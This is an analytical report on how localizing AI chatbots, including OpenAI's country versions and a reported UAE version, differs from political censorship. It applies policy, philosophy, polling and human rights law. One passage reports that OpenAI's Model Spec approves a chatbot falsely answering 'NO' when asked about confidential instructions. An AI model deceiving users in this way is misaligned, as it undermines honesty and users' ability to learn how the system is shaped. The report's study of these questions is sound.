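# Telling cultural localization of AI apart from political censorship

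## What is being adapted when an AI system is localized, and what counts as censorship?

Localization means fitting a product to the place where people use it. For most software, that means translating menus and using local date formats. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT needs more because its product is the answers it gives, so localizing it means changing how it answers to suit a place's language, customs or law. For example, a school in Estonia wants answers that fit the Estonian curriculum, and a user in Cairo wants answers that take into account when Ramadan begins. Governments may want other changes, and the techniques that adapt a model to local customs can also stop it from criticising a country's rulers. Someone reading the answers may be unable to tell which has happened.

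Two publications from 6 February 2026 show how close localization and censorship can be. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) states that localized versions of ChatGPT may change the language and tone but not the facts. On the same day, Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor, in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, that OpenAI was building a version for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that might carry content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

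### What OpenAI has promised, and for which products

The policy is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme in which OpenAI offers governments help with data centres and a customized ChatGPT for their citizens. Its promises come in two tiers.

One tier, the "red-line principles", covers every deployment. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It will not allow anyone to use them to manipulate people, exclude people on a large scale, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. It also commits to protecting users' privacy.

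The other tier covers only the products that OpenAI itself offers directly to consumers, ChatGPT above all. There, OpenAI promises that:

- people will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information;
- a local version may sound different and use another language, but both the facts it gives and the "balance" among them must stay the same;
- where the law requires an omission, every affected response will state what type of information is missing and why, without disclosing the content, and OpenAI will label any added information in the same way.

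"Balance" is hard to define. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, comes closest to defining it. It calls for attention to each position in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. In a country that jails dissenters, few people will voice dissent, so a local count of opinion would favour the government.

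The Model Spec also limits the promise. It ranks its rules by authority, from "root" rules that nobody can override down to "guidelines" that context alone can displace. Localization cannot override anything above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The rule on objectivity is above that level, so ChatGPT may omit a fact to comply with local law but not to suit local custom. If a law does require an omission, the user has only the notice. A different rule, headed "No topic is off limits", is only a guideline. Read literally, the text therefore lets a localized ChatGPT decline a sensitive subject even when no law requires it. Another passage suggests otherwise, since it counts refusing to engage with controversial topics as a form of steering the user. But that passage bars the assistant from pursuing an agenda "of its own", which arguably doesn't cover a government's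 agenda.

The largest gap is in scope, because OpenAI encourages but does not require outside developers who build on its models, and administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the consumer-tier principles. It reasons that the principles may not make sense in every case and that users can always turn to the consumer product. These passages date from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* list no change on localization.

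### What is known of the UAE version

OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the tuned version was for the UAE government's use. OpenAI's partner is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI would keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law prohibits certain content. The government version might have restrictions, but the details were still under discussion, and the report of a political line comes from one unnamed person who was describing a hope.

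Little has come out since. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI signed a group of agreements in Abu Dhabi. According to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026), they include a five-year deal with the firm Inception42 to spread OpenAI's Frontier platform through government, business and education, and a project to turn regulations into a form that AI systems can apply, using GPT models on servers inside the UAE. The article does not mention a localized ChatGPT or content rules. Two days later Rod Solaimani, OpenAI's policy lead for the region, told the state news agency WAM that the cooperation covered energy, government, investment and AI deployment (*UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026).

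*80% of young adults use ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI executive says* (Gulf News, 2026) reports that Solaimani, discussing AI sovereignty, stressed that the UAE was the third region, after the United States and Europe, where OpenAI's models could run in-country. This kind of sovereignty is separate from content, because a server's location does not by itself change an answer. The headline figure is more relevant to content. If nearly 80% of UAE residents aged 18 to 34 use ChatGPT every week, the rules for the consumer version matter to a large part of the population, whatever happens to the government's version.

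As of late 2026, the UAE version is a reported plan. If OpenAI builds it as described, a chatbot that gave Emirati civil servants the monarchy's line would break none of the promises about facts and notice, because a government buying a tool for its own staff looks like an organizational customer. Whether it would cross the red line on manipulation is arguable, and neither the policy nor the Model Spec contains a test for deciding. OpenAI's pilot for students in Estonia is a harmless case, adding local curricula and teaching methods, but it runs on ChatGPT Edu, an edition for educational institutions, so it also appears to fall among the customers whom OpenAI only encourages to keep those promises. A version for all citizens, which OpenAI for Countries also offers, would be harder to classify, because it would be a consumer product sponsored by a government.

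### Where an adaptation can be made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. Someone adapting the model can intervene in four places, two inside the weights and two outside.

Training starts with the model learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. A developer can shape the model by choosing that text, for example by adding more Emirati Arabic or leaving out dissident newspapers. Repeating this training for each country would cost too much, and OpenAI does not do it, according to Albergotti.

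The developer then tunes the weights further, a step called post-training, using sample answers for the model to imitate and ratings of which replies are better or worse. Post-training shapes a chatbot's conversational style and leads it to decline some requests. OpenAI uses it for local versions, for instance to get the model to use a dialect that was already in its original training text.

Standing instructions are text that the company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, such as instructions to answer formally, mention local holidays or avoid a certain subject. They do not change the model's weights. Filters are separate programs that check what the user types or what the model produces, and block or replace it.

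Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, run it without the company's instructions and filters, and compare its answers with those of the company's own service. Outsiders can also use matched prompts, which are identical except for one feature such as the country named, to see what triggers a restriction.

| Where the change sits | What an outsider can detect | Does it travel with a downloaded model? |
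|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps and slants, but seldom their cause, since a missing fact looks like ignorance | Yes |
| Later tuning | Refusals and slants that matched prompts bring out | Yes, though further tuning can sometimes weaken it |
| Standing instructions | Differences between the company's app and the same model run elsewhere; occasionally the leaked text | No |
| Filters | Blocked words and abrupt cut-offs; very little if the filter works silently | No |

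The Chinese government requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu put seven political statements and a handful of open questions to models from Chinese developers in early 2024. Yu compared the versions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with those on Chinese platforms, where the state's controls apply more strictly. One statement was that governments should not punish people for mocking national leaders. Qianwen's Hugging Face version defended mockery as free expression, while the version on the Chinese platform made the answer depend on the type of regime. When asked in Chinese about the rule of law, Baichuan's Hugging Face version described political interference in the legal system, while the version on the company's own website described independent courts. DeepSeek's answers followed the Party line in both places.

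The DeepSeek result is what one would expect if the restriction were in the weights. It does not show whether the training text or later tuning caused the restriction, and Yu offers both as explanations. The sample was small, and Qianwen and Baichuan sometimes reversed their answers when Yu repeated a question, so some of the differences may be noise. The models are also long out of date. The method is sound, but outsiders could not apply it to the UAE version because OpenAI does not publish the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, and outsiders could not question a chatbot reserved for officials.

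Asking a chatbot about its instructions is not a reliable way to learn what they are. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an outright lie is preferable to disclosing instructions explicitly marked confidential. In one example, a secret instruction bans a certain word, and when the user presses for a yes or no on whether the chatbot has seen the instruction's wording, the approved reply is a false "NO". OpenAI expects such cases to be very rare in normal use. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it also pledged never to use system messages, its term for its own standing instructions, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. That pledge mentions only one of the four layers. The same post says the Model Spec describes the model and not the entire product, which has further layers of monitoring and policy enforcement.

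### Three meanings of censorship

In its narrowest sense, censorship is suppression of speech required by a state through law, licence or order. A wider sense includes suppression by any body powerful enough to enforce it, such as a church, an employer or a technology company. The American Civil Liberties Union uses the word this way when it counts private pressure groups among possible censors. The broadest sense covers selection of any kind. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described a structural censorship that needs no censor, because the setting in which people speak already determines what they can say and still be heard.

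An example in OpenAI's Model Spec shows how the three definitions differ. A user asks about the story of Tiananmen Square, and a sample bad answer dwells on monuments and national celebrations without mentioning the 1989 massacre. Under the narrow definition, this answer is censorship if Chinese officials required the developer to train the model that way, but only a bad answer if an American company's over-cautious tuning produced the same text. Under the wider definition, it is censorship in both cases. OpenAI's label for the answer, "Censors / evades the point of the question", fits this wider definition because it applies no matter who gave the order. Under the broadest definition, even the answer OpenAI approves, which describes the massacre, is censorship because it selects a few facts out of thousands.

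The broadest definition covers every answer, so it cannot distinguish the Estonian curriculum from a ban on criticising a ruler. It does rest on a fair point, since the global ChatGPT is also the product of choices and there is no neutral original from which local versions depart. The wider definition is harder to dismiss, because a user who never learns of the massacre has lost the same thing whether a company or a government withheld it. Its weakness is that it groups an editorial decision, which the company can reverse and a competitor can exploit, with an order that binds every company in the country.

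The narrow definition keeps those apart but misses pressure that never becomes an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had only written to book distributors about titles it found objectionable, but the US Supreme Court treated the letters as a system of informal censorship. Investment can create pressure even less visibly. MGX, an investment vehicle backed by G42, bought into OpenAI in October 2025, as Albergotti noted. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) discusses the November agreements alongside the company's search for a huge new round of funding with help from Middle Eastern investors. None of this is evidence that anyone pressured OpenAI about content, but it does show why a government in that position might never need to put a demand in writing.

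The rest of this report therefore uses "political censorship" in the narrow sense, widened to cover informal pressure: restricting expression or information, under state compulsion or pressure, to shield those in power or their policies from criticism or organised opposition. "Localization" keeps the meaning it had at the start, and the two overlap. Adapting a chatbot to local law is localization even where the law forbids criticism of the ruler, but in that case it is also censorship.

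Observers usually can't see whether a state was involved or what its purpose was, so the tests below rely on indirect signs. The tests must give the same result for a democracy as for a monarchy when the facts are alike.

- Did the people whose culture the change invokes ask for it, or only their government?
- Does the restriction meet the three-part test of human rights law, under which a limit on expression must have a basis in law, serve a listed aim, and be necessary and proportionate?
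- Can the user still get the same facts, in whatever tone?
- Does the rule bar a subject whatever anyone says about it, or does it bar one opinion and allow the others?
- Is the harm that the rule cites real, or is it a pretext, a stated reason that is not the reason for adopting or applying the rule?
- Does the restriction change what users in other countries can read?
- Does the provider tell users that it withheld something, under which rule and for what reason?
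- Can users switch the filter off, or turn to another service without it?

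## Who may say what a culture requires?

Before a company can adapt a chatbot to a culture, someone has to say what that culture requires, and usually a government does. The company, which is often foreign, can take the government's word or look for evidence of what the people themselves think. There are serious arguments for taking the government's word.

### The case for deferring to the state

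The main argument for letting a country decide what its culture requires is self-government. A people that runs its own affairs may decide how its members speak to and about one another, and nobody elected OpenAI to decide this for them. Asian and Pacific governments set out the principle in the Bangkok Declaration (officially the *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia*, 1993) while preparing for a United Nations conference on human rights. China, Singapore and the UAE were among the 34 governments that took part. They called human rights universal but asked others to bear in mind "national and regional particularities and various historical, cultural and religious backgrounds". The declaration also claims for every country the right to determine its own political system, and it does not mention freedom of expression.

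Some of these governments also claimed that Asian societies put order and duty to the community ahead of individual liberty, so political freedoms matter less there than in the West. This claim came to be known as "Asian values", and its best-known advocate was Lee Kuan Yew, a former prime minister of Singapore. At Bangkok, Malaysia asked for a balance between individual and community rights, and the leader of Indonesia's delegation asked how people who could not read were supposed to express opinions freely (Walsh, 1993, *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings*).

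Importing foreign norms can also do harm. Thailand's prime minister, Chuan Leekpai, told the meeting that change "must emerge primarily from within", as The Independent reported. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka (1998) gives an example of the harm in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*. Ethnic Russians in the Baltic republics defended their settlement there as part of their human right to move freely within the Soviet Union, even where it was turning the indigenous inhabitants into a minority in their own homeland. A right that sounded neutral thus favoured the stronger group. A chatbot tuned to American ideas of frankness and sold everywhere could have a similar but milder effect.

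Another reason to give local officials a say is that they tend to know more about local risks. An official in Jakarta is more likely than an engineer in San Francisco to know which joke about a religious minority could start a riot, and would have to deal with one if it happened.

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the most careful version of the case for deference. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that liberal democracies should accept some non-liberal societies, which he called "decent" peoples, as equals. A decent people does not attack others, and its laws secure certain human rights for everyone, including life, freedom from slavery, personal property and enough liberty of conscience to practise a religion. It need not give each citizen a vote. Kazanistan, Rawls's imaginary example, reserves its highest offices for Muslims but lets other faiths flourish. He argued that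 refusing to respect such a people would cause bitterness and might well stifle reforms that its members would otherwise make themselves.

Freedom of speech is not on Rawls's list of human rights. Niesen (2018), in *Kant and Rawls on Free Speech in Autocracies*, criticised this omission and proposed protecting a core of speech about rights and justice. But Rawls did require a "decent consultation hierarchy", in which every group has a body that speaks for it, members can express political dissent at some stage, and the government must give a conscientious reply. Officials may not dismiss dissenters as incompetent, and dissenters who find the reply unsatisfactory may protest again. In Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined example of a decent society, such dissent has improved the position of women. Rawls did not count a regime as decent if it honours most human rights but denies its people a meaningful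 role in decisions. He called such a regime a "benevolent absolutism". He also noted that rulers have often used consultation to extract pledges of loyalty or to gauge the strength of the opposition.

Rawls's argument supports deference only to governments that have to answer their critics. It might cover a ban on insulting the ruler, since Rawls required dissent to stay within the society's shared idea of the common good. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot that hides objections to a policy, because people cannot raise objections they never learn of. Rawls was also writing about sanctions between states, and a company that declines to build a product is not imposing one.

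The argument from knowledge compares the government with the foreign company but leaves out the people who live in the culture. They know it at least as well as any ministry and often disagree about it.

### Disagreement inside a culture

In the week before the governments met in Bangkok, about 240 people from 110 non-governmental organizations (NGOs) in the region held their own meeting there. Their declaration, which Walsh reprinted, described universal human rights standards as "rooted in many cultures". It also covered freedom of expression, which their governments left out. The NGOs wrote that national security or law and order was often the pretext for restricting it, and they called this "a facade for authoritarianism". They also blamed imperialism for much of the region's poverty and wrote that people who enjoy rights owe something to their community, so they were not simply repeating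 Western views. The governments disagreed among themselves, and Japan denied that expressing concern about grave violations amounted to interference.

Nobody had elected the NGOs either, and people who join human rights groups are not a cross-section of society, so their meeting is weak evidence of what most Asians thought in 1993. But the Asian values argument assumed that people across the region shared an outlook, and the existence of an organised body of Asians who rejected the argument is strong evidence that they did not. The Carnegie Council's *Refining Definitions of Human Rights* (1994) describes a seminar at which Sidney Jones, then the head of the monitoring group Asia Watch, drew this conclusion.

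The Indian economist Amartya Sen challenged the history behind the argument in a lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). He pointed out that no ancient society, Western or Asian, believed in political freedom for everyone. Aristotle valued freedom but did not extend it to women or slaves. Sen therefore looked for parts of the modern idea, such as tolerance of other people's beliefs, and found them in Asia too. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka had inscriptions urging respect for all sects carved across his empire. In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that no one should interfere with a man on account of religion. When a disciple asked how to serve a prince, Confucius answered, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him."

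Sen did not present these men as democrats. The same enactments by Akbar ordered the forcible return of any young Hindu woman who had left her father's family for a Muslim lover. The history refutes the idea that freedom is foreign to Asia, but it can't establish what people in Singapore or Abu Dhabi want today. Confucius recommended frankness, not ridicule, so a government could accept all of Sen's evidence and still forbid jokes about its leader. Sen's moral point does not depend on the history. The people whose rights are in dispute are themselves Asians, and Western wrongdoing does not reduce what they are owed.

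Lee's second defence was that authoritarian rule speeds up economic growth. Sen replied that statistical studies found no clear relation in either direction, and that no independent democracy with a relatively free press had ever suffered a substantial famine. This defence has little to do with culture, because it would justify the same restrictions in any poor country.

If traditions contain both tolerance and obedience, somebody has to choose which to call essential. In an essay that WLUML, a women's rights network, reprinted as *Undoing the 'package picture' of cultures* (2004), the philosopher Uma Narayan examined how people make that choice. The "package picture" is the view that cultures are sealed off from one another and have fixed contents. Narayan argued that powerful members of a society decide what counts as its culture through "selective labelling", describing the changes they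 like as compatible with tradition and the changes they dislike as betrayals of it. In her example from Sierra Leone, communities dropped nearly all the elaborate training and ritual that used to precede female circumcision because they no longer had the time or money, but they still defended the cutting itself as a way to preserve tradition.

An outsider can look for selective labelling. A government that puts an American chatbot into its ministries and schools has accepted a very large change in how people learn and work. If the same government then objects that political satire is alien to local culture, the company can ask why satire threatens tradition when the chatbot does not. The government may have a good answer, since societies can reasonably welcome some changes and refuse others, but Narayan points out that the people giving such answers are often the ones who gain from them.

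Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese-born scholar of Islamic law, accepted more of the case for deference than Sen or Narayan did. *Abdullahi An-Na'im's Philosophy on Islam and Human Rights* (Baderin 2010) quotes his view that human rights work only when they have enough "cultural and religious legitimacy" to move people to act. For Muslims, that means making the case for human rights in Islamic terms, and An-Na'im expects conversations among Muslims to achieve far more than pressure from abroad. He knew such conversations could be dangerous. His teacher, Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, argued that Sudan's government had misread Islam, and the government hanged him in 1985.

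An-Na'im's position counts against a chatbot that lectures Muslim users on reform in the vocabulary of an American university, which would probably persuade few of them. It also counts against one that gives only the state's reading of Islam, because leaving out Muslim scholars who dispute that reading removes the debate he relies on. A chatbot adapted as his argument suggests would explain the disagreement in terms that local believers use.

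### Protecting a group or restricting its members

Kymlicka's distinction between external protections and internal restrictions helps to sort individual rules. He developed it in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) for minorities such as the Québécois and indigenous peoples. An *external protection* shields a group from the decisions of a more powerful society around it. An *internal restriction* limits what the group's own members may do, in the name of tradition or unity. Kymlicka defends many external protections, such as reserving land for an indigenous people or making newcomers wait before they can vote in local elections. He opposes internal restrictions on basic liberties because, as he wrote in 1998, they leave the weak "vulnerable to the whims of the powerful within their own communities".

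If South Korea required chatbots to address adults in polite Korean, which has its own verb endings, instead of the familiar style used among friends, the rule would be an external protection. The distinction depends on who the outsider is, whose conduct the rule limits, and how it affects a member of the group who dislikes it. Here the outsider is a foreign company whose model might otherwise carry the informality of American English into Korean. The rule limits the company's product and does not oblige any user to speak politely. A Korean who finds honorifics stuffy would have to read them, but could still ask the chatbot for help writing an essay against them.

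A government might also forbid chatbots to mock the country's ruler. It may cite the same outsider and say that it does not want an American machine ridiculing its head of state. But chatbots write satire when users ask for it, and these users are mostly the ruler's own subjects. The rule therefore limits them, which makes it an internal restriction. A subject who asks for a rude limerick is refused, and has no lawful substitute if the law also punishes people for writing their own. If the government were really worried about foreign propaganda, it could act against organised foreign campaigns without blocking satire that its own subjects request.

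A small change can turn a rule from cultural localization into political censorship, or the reverse. If the Korean chatbot had to use honorifics for the president in every sentence, even in a user's draft of an opposition leaflet, the rule on address would restrict political speech.

The distinction has weak points. Some rules both protect a group and restrict its members. Teaching only in the local language, for example, protects that language from a larger one but takes a choice away from parents who would prefer the larger one. Critics of Kymlicka add that some groups could not survive without limiting their members. His idea is also harder to apply to states, because he was writing about minorities that had little power. A state has courts and police, so it needs less protection than a minority does and can restrict its people far more severely. The UAE is an unusual case because its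 citizens make up only about a tenth of its residents. They could reasonably ask for an AI that handles Emirati Arabic and Emirati customs well, but that request does not justify the political line that the government reportedly hoped for, which would restrict citizens along with everyone else.

Three questions follow from these arguments, and a company could put them to any rule that a government defends as cultural.

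A cultural rule doesn't need unanimous support, but people who dislike it should still be able to regard it as fair to live under, as a Korean who finds honorifics stuffy probably does. A company can look for the rule's local opponents, read what they have written and ask them whether they consider it fair. If it finds no opponents, either everyone agrees with the rule or those who disagree are afraid to say so.

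*Could they contest it?* This question should carry the most weight because it separates agreement from fear. The evidence is whether anyone has campaigned against such a rule without punishment, whether a court or parliament has ever changed one, and whether officials gave reasons when people objected, as Rawls required. Another check is to ask the chatbot for the case against the rule. If it sets out that case, the rule is at least open to argument, but a rule that also bars discussion of itself fails the test.

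*Does the rule protect the governed or those who govern?* A ban on slurs against a minority protects people with little power, while a ban on mocking the ruler protects the person with the most. Some rules protect both, as when a rule protecting everyone's medical records also covers the ruler's. The test is whether the ruler gets protection that ordinary people do not. Rules that claim to protect God or public morals are harder to classify and need their own section.

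### Asking the public

Polling seems to avoid this problem, because the company can adopt a restriction on AI that most people in a country want without relying on the government's account or its own. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, commissioned YouGov and its partners to survey people in 33 countries about free speech in October 2024, including some questions about generative AI. The journalist Angele Latham put the number of respondents at over 52,000.

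In every country surveyed, fewer than half of people supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag, according to *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, an article by the think tank's director for the American free-speech group FIRE. Approval of AI deepfakes of politicians (realistic fake images or recordings) did not exceed 38% in any country. In every country except Taiwan, the most popular option was for governments and technology companies to regulate AI together.

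The public was far more permissive about criticism of governments. The Wire's *India Ranks 24th Among 33 Countries in Index* (2025) reported that median support for allowing it was 90% across the 33 countries. A government therefore can't use its people's dislike of AI blasphemy as evidence that they want AI to avoid criticising ministers. The deepfake figures are weak evidence for that too, because a deepfake, unlike a satirical poem, can deceive viewers about what a politician did.

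A country's general reputation was also a poor guide to its views on AI. Indonesia ranked near the bottom in overall support for free speech, yet Indonesians were among the most tolerant of political deepfakes, along with people in India, Hungary, Taiwan and South Korea. France, Germany and Britain were among the least tolerant. A company that designed a strict Indonesian chatbot and a permissive French one based on cultural stereotypes would have had the public's views on deepfakes backwards.

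The survey can also show when someone falsely claims to speak for the people. Hungary and Venezuela ranked among the top five countries for popular support of free speech, along with Norway, Denmark and Sweden, but The Future of Free Speech found that both countries allowed much less of it than their people wanted. A Venezuelan official who defended censorship as part of Venezuelan culture would have been contradicting public opinion.

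Even if a majority wants the ruler shielded from mockery, the dissenter's claim still stands. People who dislike jokes about the ruler can already avoid them by not asking for any, so a ban only adds control over the people who do ask. The right to criticise exists for those the majority has outvoted, so a majority vote cannot settle whether they should have it. Majorities also change when people hear arguments, and banning one side's arguments helps keep today's majority in place. Polls are a better guide to choices that have to go one way or another, such as which form of address a chatbot uses before a user has expressed a preference, where following the majority does the minority little harm.

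The public may not trust the people who would enforce its wishes. In a May 2025 FIRE poll of Americans, 41% thought protecting people from misinformation was more important than protecting free speech in politics, but 69% were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials.

Polls can also mislead where criticism is dangerous. If a stranger calls to ask whether citizens should be free to mock the president, people have an obvious reason to say no. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for misstating what one wants because of perceived pressure. Each false answer makes dissent look rarer than it is, which gives others more reason to hide theirs.

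Researchers can get around some of this with a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president". If the first half averages 1.4 and the second 2.0, the difference of 0.6 implies that 60% support the president, yet no individual has revealed a view. Frye and colleagues (2017) used the method in Russia in 2015 and found that support for Vladimir Putin was within about ten percentage points of what direct questions had shown, so most of it appeared to be genuine. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found a much wider gap in China, where over 90% backed the Communist Party's leadership when asked directly but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. The technique has its own errors, because people tend to undercount on longer lists. It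 also can't show what people would think if they had been free to read opposing views.

The size of the distortion therefore varies, and a company cannot assume there is none. The survey of 33 countries offers little help, since it did not include China, Russia or any Gulf monarchy. It also found that support for free speech tends to be higher where speech is freer. Restrictions that reflect a country's culture would produce this pattern, but so would restrictions that teach people to disapprove of free speech, or to say that they do. A government therefore cannot cite the pattern as proof that its restrictions reflect its culture.

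Some poll results from repressive countries are usable because fear mostly pushes answers towards support for the government. Few people will pretend to oppose a government that might punish them for it, so the dissent a poll records there is probably a minimum. The Business Standard's *People want free speech—for themselves*, which discusses an earlier round of the survey, reports substantial support for the right to criticise the government in Egypt, Turkey and Russia despite tight policing. That result deserves more trust than a large majority for censorship in the same countries would. Pollsters can also ask people how free they feel to speak, as the Pew Research Center did in 35 countries for *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally*, although a frightened respondent may not answer that honestly either.

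## What does human rights law demand of a limit on what an AI may say?

A government can misreport what its people want, and frightened people may not answer a poll truthfully. Human rights law gives a company a standard that depends on neither source, because it requires the state to justify each restriction. The central text on speech is Article 19 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty with 175 member states as of March 2026.

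### What Article 19 protects

The article first protects the right to hold opinions, without exception. It then protects freedom of expression, including freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers". Someone who asks a chatbot a question is seeking information, and someone who reads the answer is receiving it. A filter can therefore interfere with freedom of expression even if users can still say whatever they like.

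States may limit expression only if the limit passes a three-part test. The fullest guide to the test is *General comment No. 34* (2011) from the UN Human Rights Committee, the 18 independent experts who monitor how states apply the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee's comments do not bind states as the Covenant does, but they carry a lot of weight. *General comment No. 34* puts the burden of proof on the state, and a restriction that fails any part of the test breaches the Covenant.

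The restriction must be "provided by law". A statute meets this requirement only if people can read it and adjust their conduct to it, and if it doesn't give officials unlimited discretion over what to forbid. The restriction also can't rest on traditional, religious or other customary law. If a ministry tells a company that the local culture forbids a subject but can't point to a published law, the restriction fails on this ground alone.

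A limit on what an AI may say must also serve an aim on a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Culture, national dignity and social harmony are not on the list. A government that wants to protect them has to show that a listed aim covers the case. It may use the restriction only for the purpose it gave when adopting the restriction.

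Finally, the restriction must be "necessary", which includes being proportionate. The state has to identify a precise threat and show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The measure must be able to avert the threat, be the least intrusive one that would work, and do no more damage than the interest it protects can justify.

The UN Human Rights Committee says that heads of state are legitimately open to criticism and political opposition, and that insulting a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty. It also says that the law should not punish an insult more severely just because of whom it targets, and that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army.

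The Committee "expresses concern" about laws on lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, but it calls most blasphemy laws incompatible with the Covenant. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes laws that penalize criticism of authority as incompatible with the Covenant. That is a reasonable conclusion from the Committee's comment, but it goes slightly further than the text on lèse-majesté. It is safer to apply the test to each use of such a law.

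### A limerick about the king

Thailand joined the Covenant in 1996. Section 112 of its Criminal Code sets a prison term of three to fifteen years for defaming, insulting or threatening the king, queen, heir or regent. Suppose the government cites section 112 and orders an AI company to make its chatbot refuse when a student in Bangkok asks for a limerick about the cost of the royal household.

Section 112 is a published statute, so it meets part of the requirement of law, but the word "insults" makes the rest harder to meet. A Thai court tried a man named Phumphengphut for a speech about the monarchy. According to a complaint on his behalf, set out in a 2025 opinion of the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, the defence argued that he had spoken respectfully and had discussed the king's role in a democracy, but the court called the speech "inappropriate" and "offensive". Another defendant,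 Pimsiri Petchnamrob, faced charges over a speech in which she cited a UN expert's criticism of the lèse-majesté law itself, according to JURIST's *UN experts condemn Thailand for using lèse-majesté laws against pro-democracy activists*. In January 2025, UN experts called the law "harsh and vague", the South China Morning Post reported.

If even respectful speech can lead to a trial, the student can't know which limericks are lawful. Neither can the company, which would probably make the model refuse them all. The Thai government could reply that courts everywhere have to interpret words like "insult". That reply has some force, so the case against the order should not rest on vagueness alone.

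The order arguably serves one of the listed aims, protecting reputations, because the king is a person with a reputation. The Thai code places section 112 among offences against the security of the kingdom, but it is hard to see how a joke about household spending endangers the country. Reverence for the monarchy as an institution is not a listed aim. This part of the test rules out few restrictions, because a government can nearly always name a suitable aim.

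The order clearly fails on necessity. Only the student who asked for the limerick would see it. It could affect the king's reputation only if the student published it, and the state could act then. The defamation law that protects every other Thai is also a less intrusive measure. Even that law should not cover most satire, because the UN Human Rights Committee says defamation laws should not apply to expression that by its nature cannot be verified. The Committee also says prison is never an appropriate penalty for defamation.

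A refusal would be much easier to justify if the student instead asked for a verse urging people to shoot the king, or for a fake news report accusing him of murder.

The *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* already applies the three-part test to restrictions that states adopt in response to AI, and it warns states against suppressing satire and political commentary. The officials who monitor free expression for the UN and for regional bodies in Europe, the Americas and Africa (the OSCE, OAS and ACHPR) issued it in October 2025.

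### Why a rule on polite address is different

The Korean rule on polite address does not need to pass the test, because it does not restrict users' expression. It does require the company to make its product speak a certain way, but only individuals hold rights under the Covenant.

Some language rules restrict expression even when their purpose is to protect a culture. Quebec once banned outdoor commercial signs in English to protect French. In *Ballantyne v. Canada* (1993), the Human Rights Committee found that the ban violated Article 19 because Quebec could have protected French in other ways, such as by requiring signs in both languages. The ban was an external protection in Kymlicka's sense, since it shielded a minority from a larger society, but it still violated Article 19. By the same reasoning, a government could probably require chatbots to offer polite Korean, but it would struggle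 to justify forbidding them to answer in anything else.

### How much latitude a state gets

The European Court of Human Rights enforces a separate treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, in 46 countries. Article 10 contains a similar three-part test, but the Court often allows national authorities some latitude in deciding whether a restriction is necessary. Lawyers call this the *margin of appreciation*.

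The European Court of Human Rights explained the margin of appreciation, the latitude it leaves to national authorities, in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), after British authorities seized a book for schoolchildren that included advice about sex. The Court ruled for Britain. It found no common European view of morals and thought that national authorities, being in close contact with their own societies, were better placed than international judges to decide what protecting morals required.

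The margin is narrower for political speech. Spain's Supreme Court sentenced Arnaldo Otegi, a Basque separatist politician, to a year in prison for saying that King Juan Carlos was in charge of torturers. In *Otegi Mondragon v. Spain* (2011), the European Court found a violation, holding that the king's neutral position in Spanish politics did not shield him from criticism of how he performed his official duties. The Court has also protected satire. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), it ruled for a man whom a Turkish court had convicted of insulting the president by sharing a caricature and a captioned photograph on Facebook.

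The margin exists because officials may know better than foreign judges what shocks parents in their country. That local knowledge is no longer a good reason to trust their judgment when the speech criticises the officials themselves, because they have an interest in the outcome. Voters also need to hear criticism to decide whether to keep a government, so a government that controls criticism weakens the main check on its power.

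The European Court of Human Rights gives states some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, to judge whether a restriction on speech is necessary. The UN Human Rights Committee rejects that doctrine and judges necessity for itself. The difference matters less for political speech, where the European Court gives states little latitude, than for morals and religion, where it has given them much more.

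In *Handyside*, the European Court of Human Rights said that a state's margin of appreciation goes together with European supervision, so judges outside the country can overrule the state. No such court has authority over the UAE. A company that used the margin to give every government the benefit of the doubt would therefore allow the UAE more latitude than the Court allows Spain.

### What the test asks of companies

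The Covenant binds states, so a company cannot breach it by limiting what its AI may say. The duty to protect people from private interference with their expression also falls on states.

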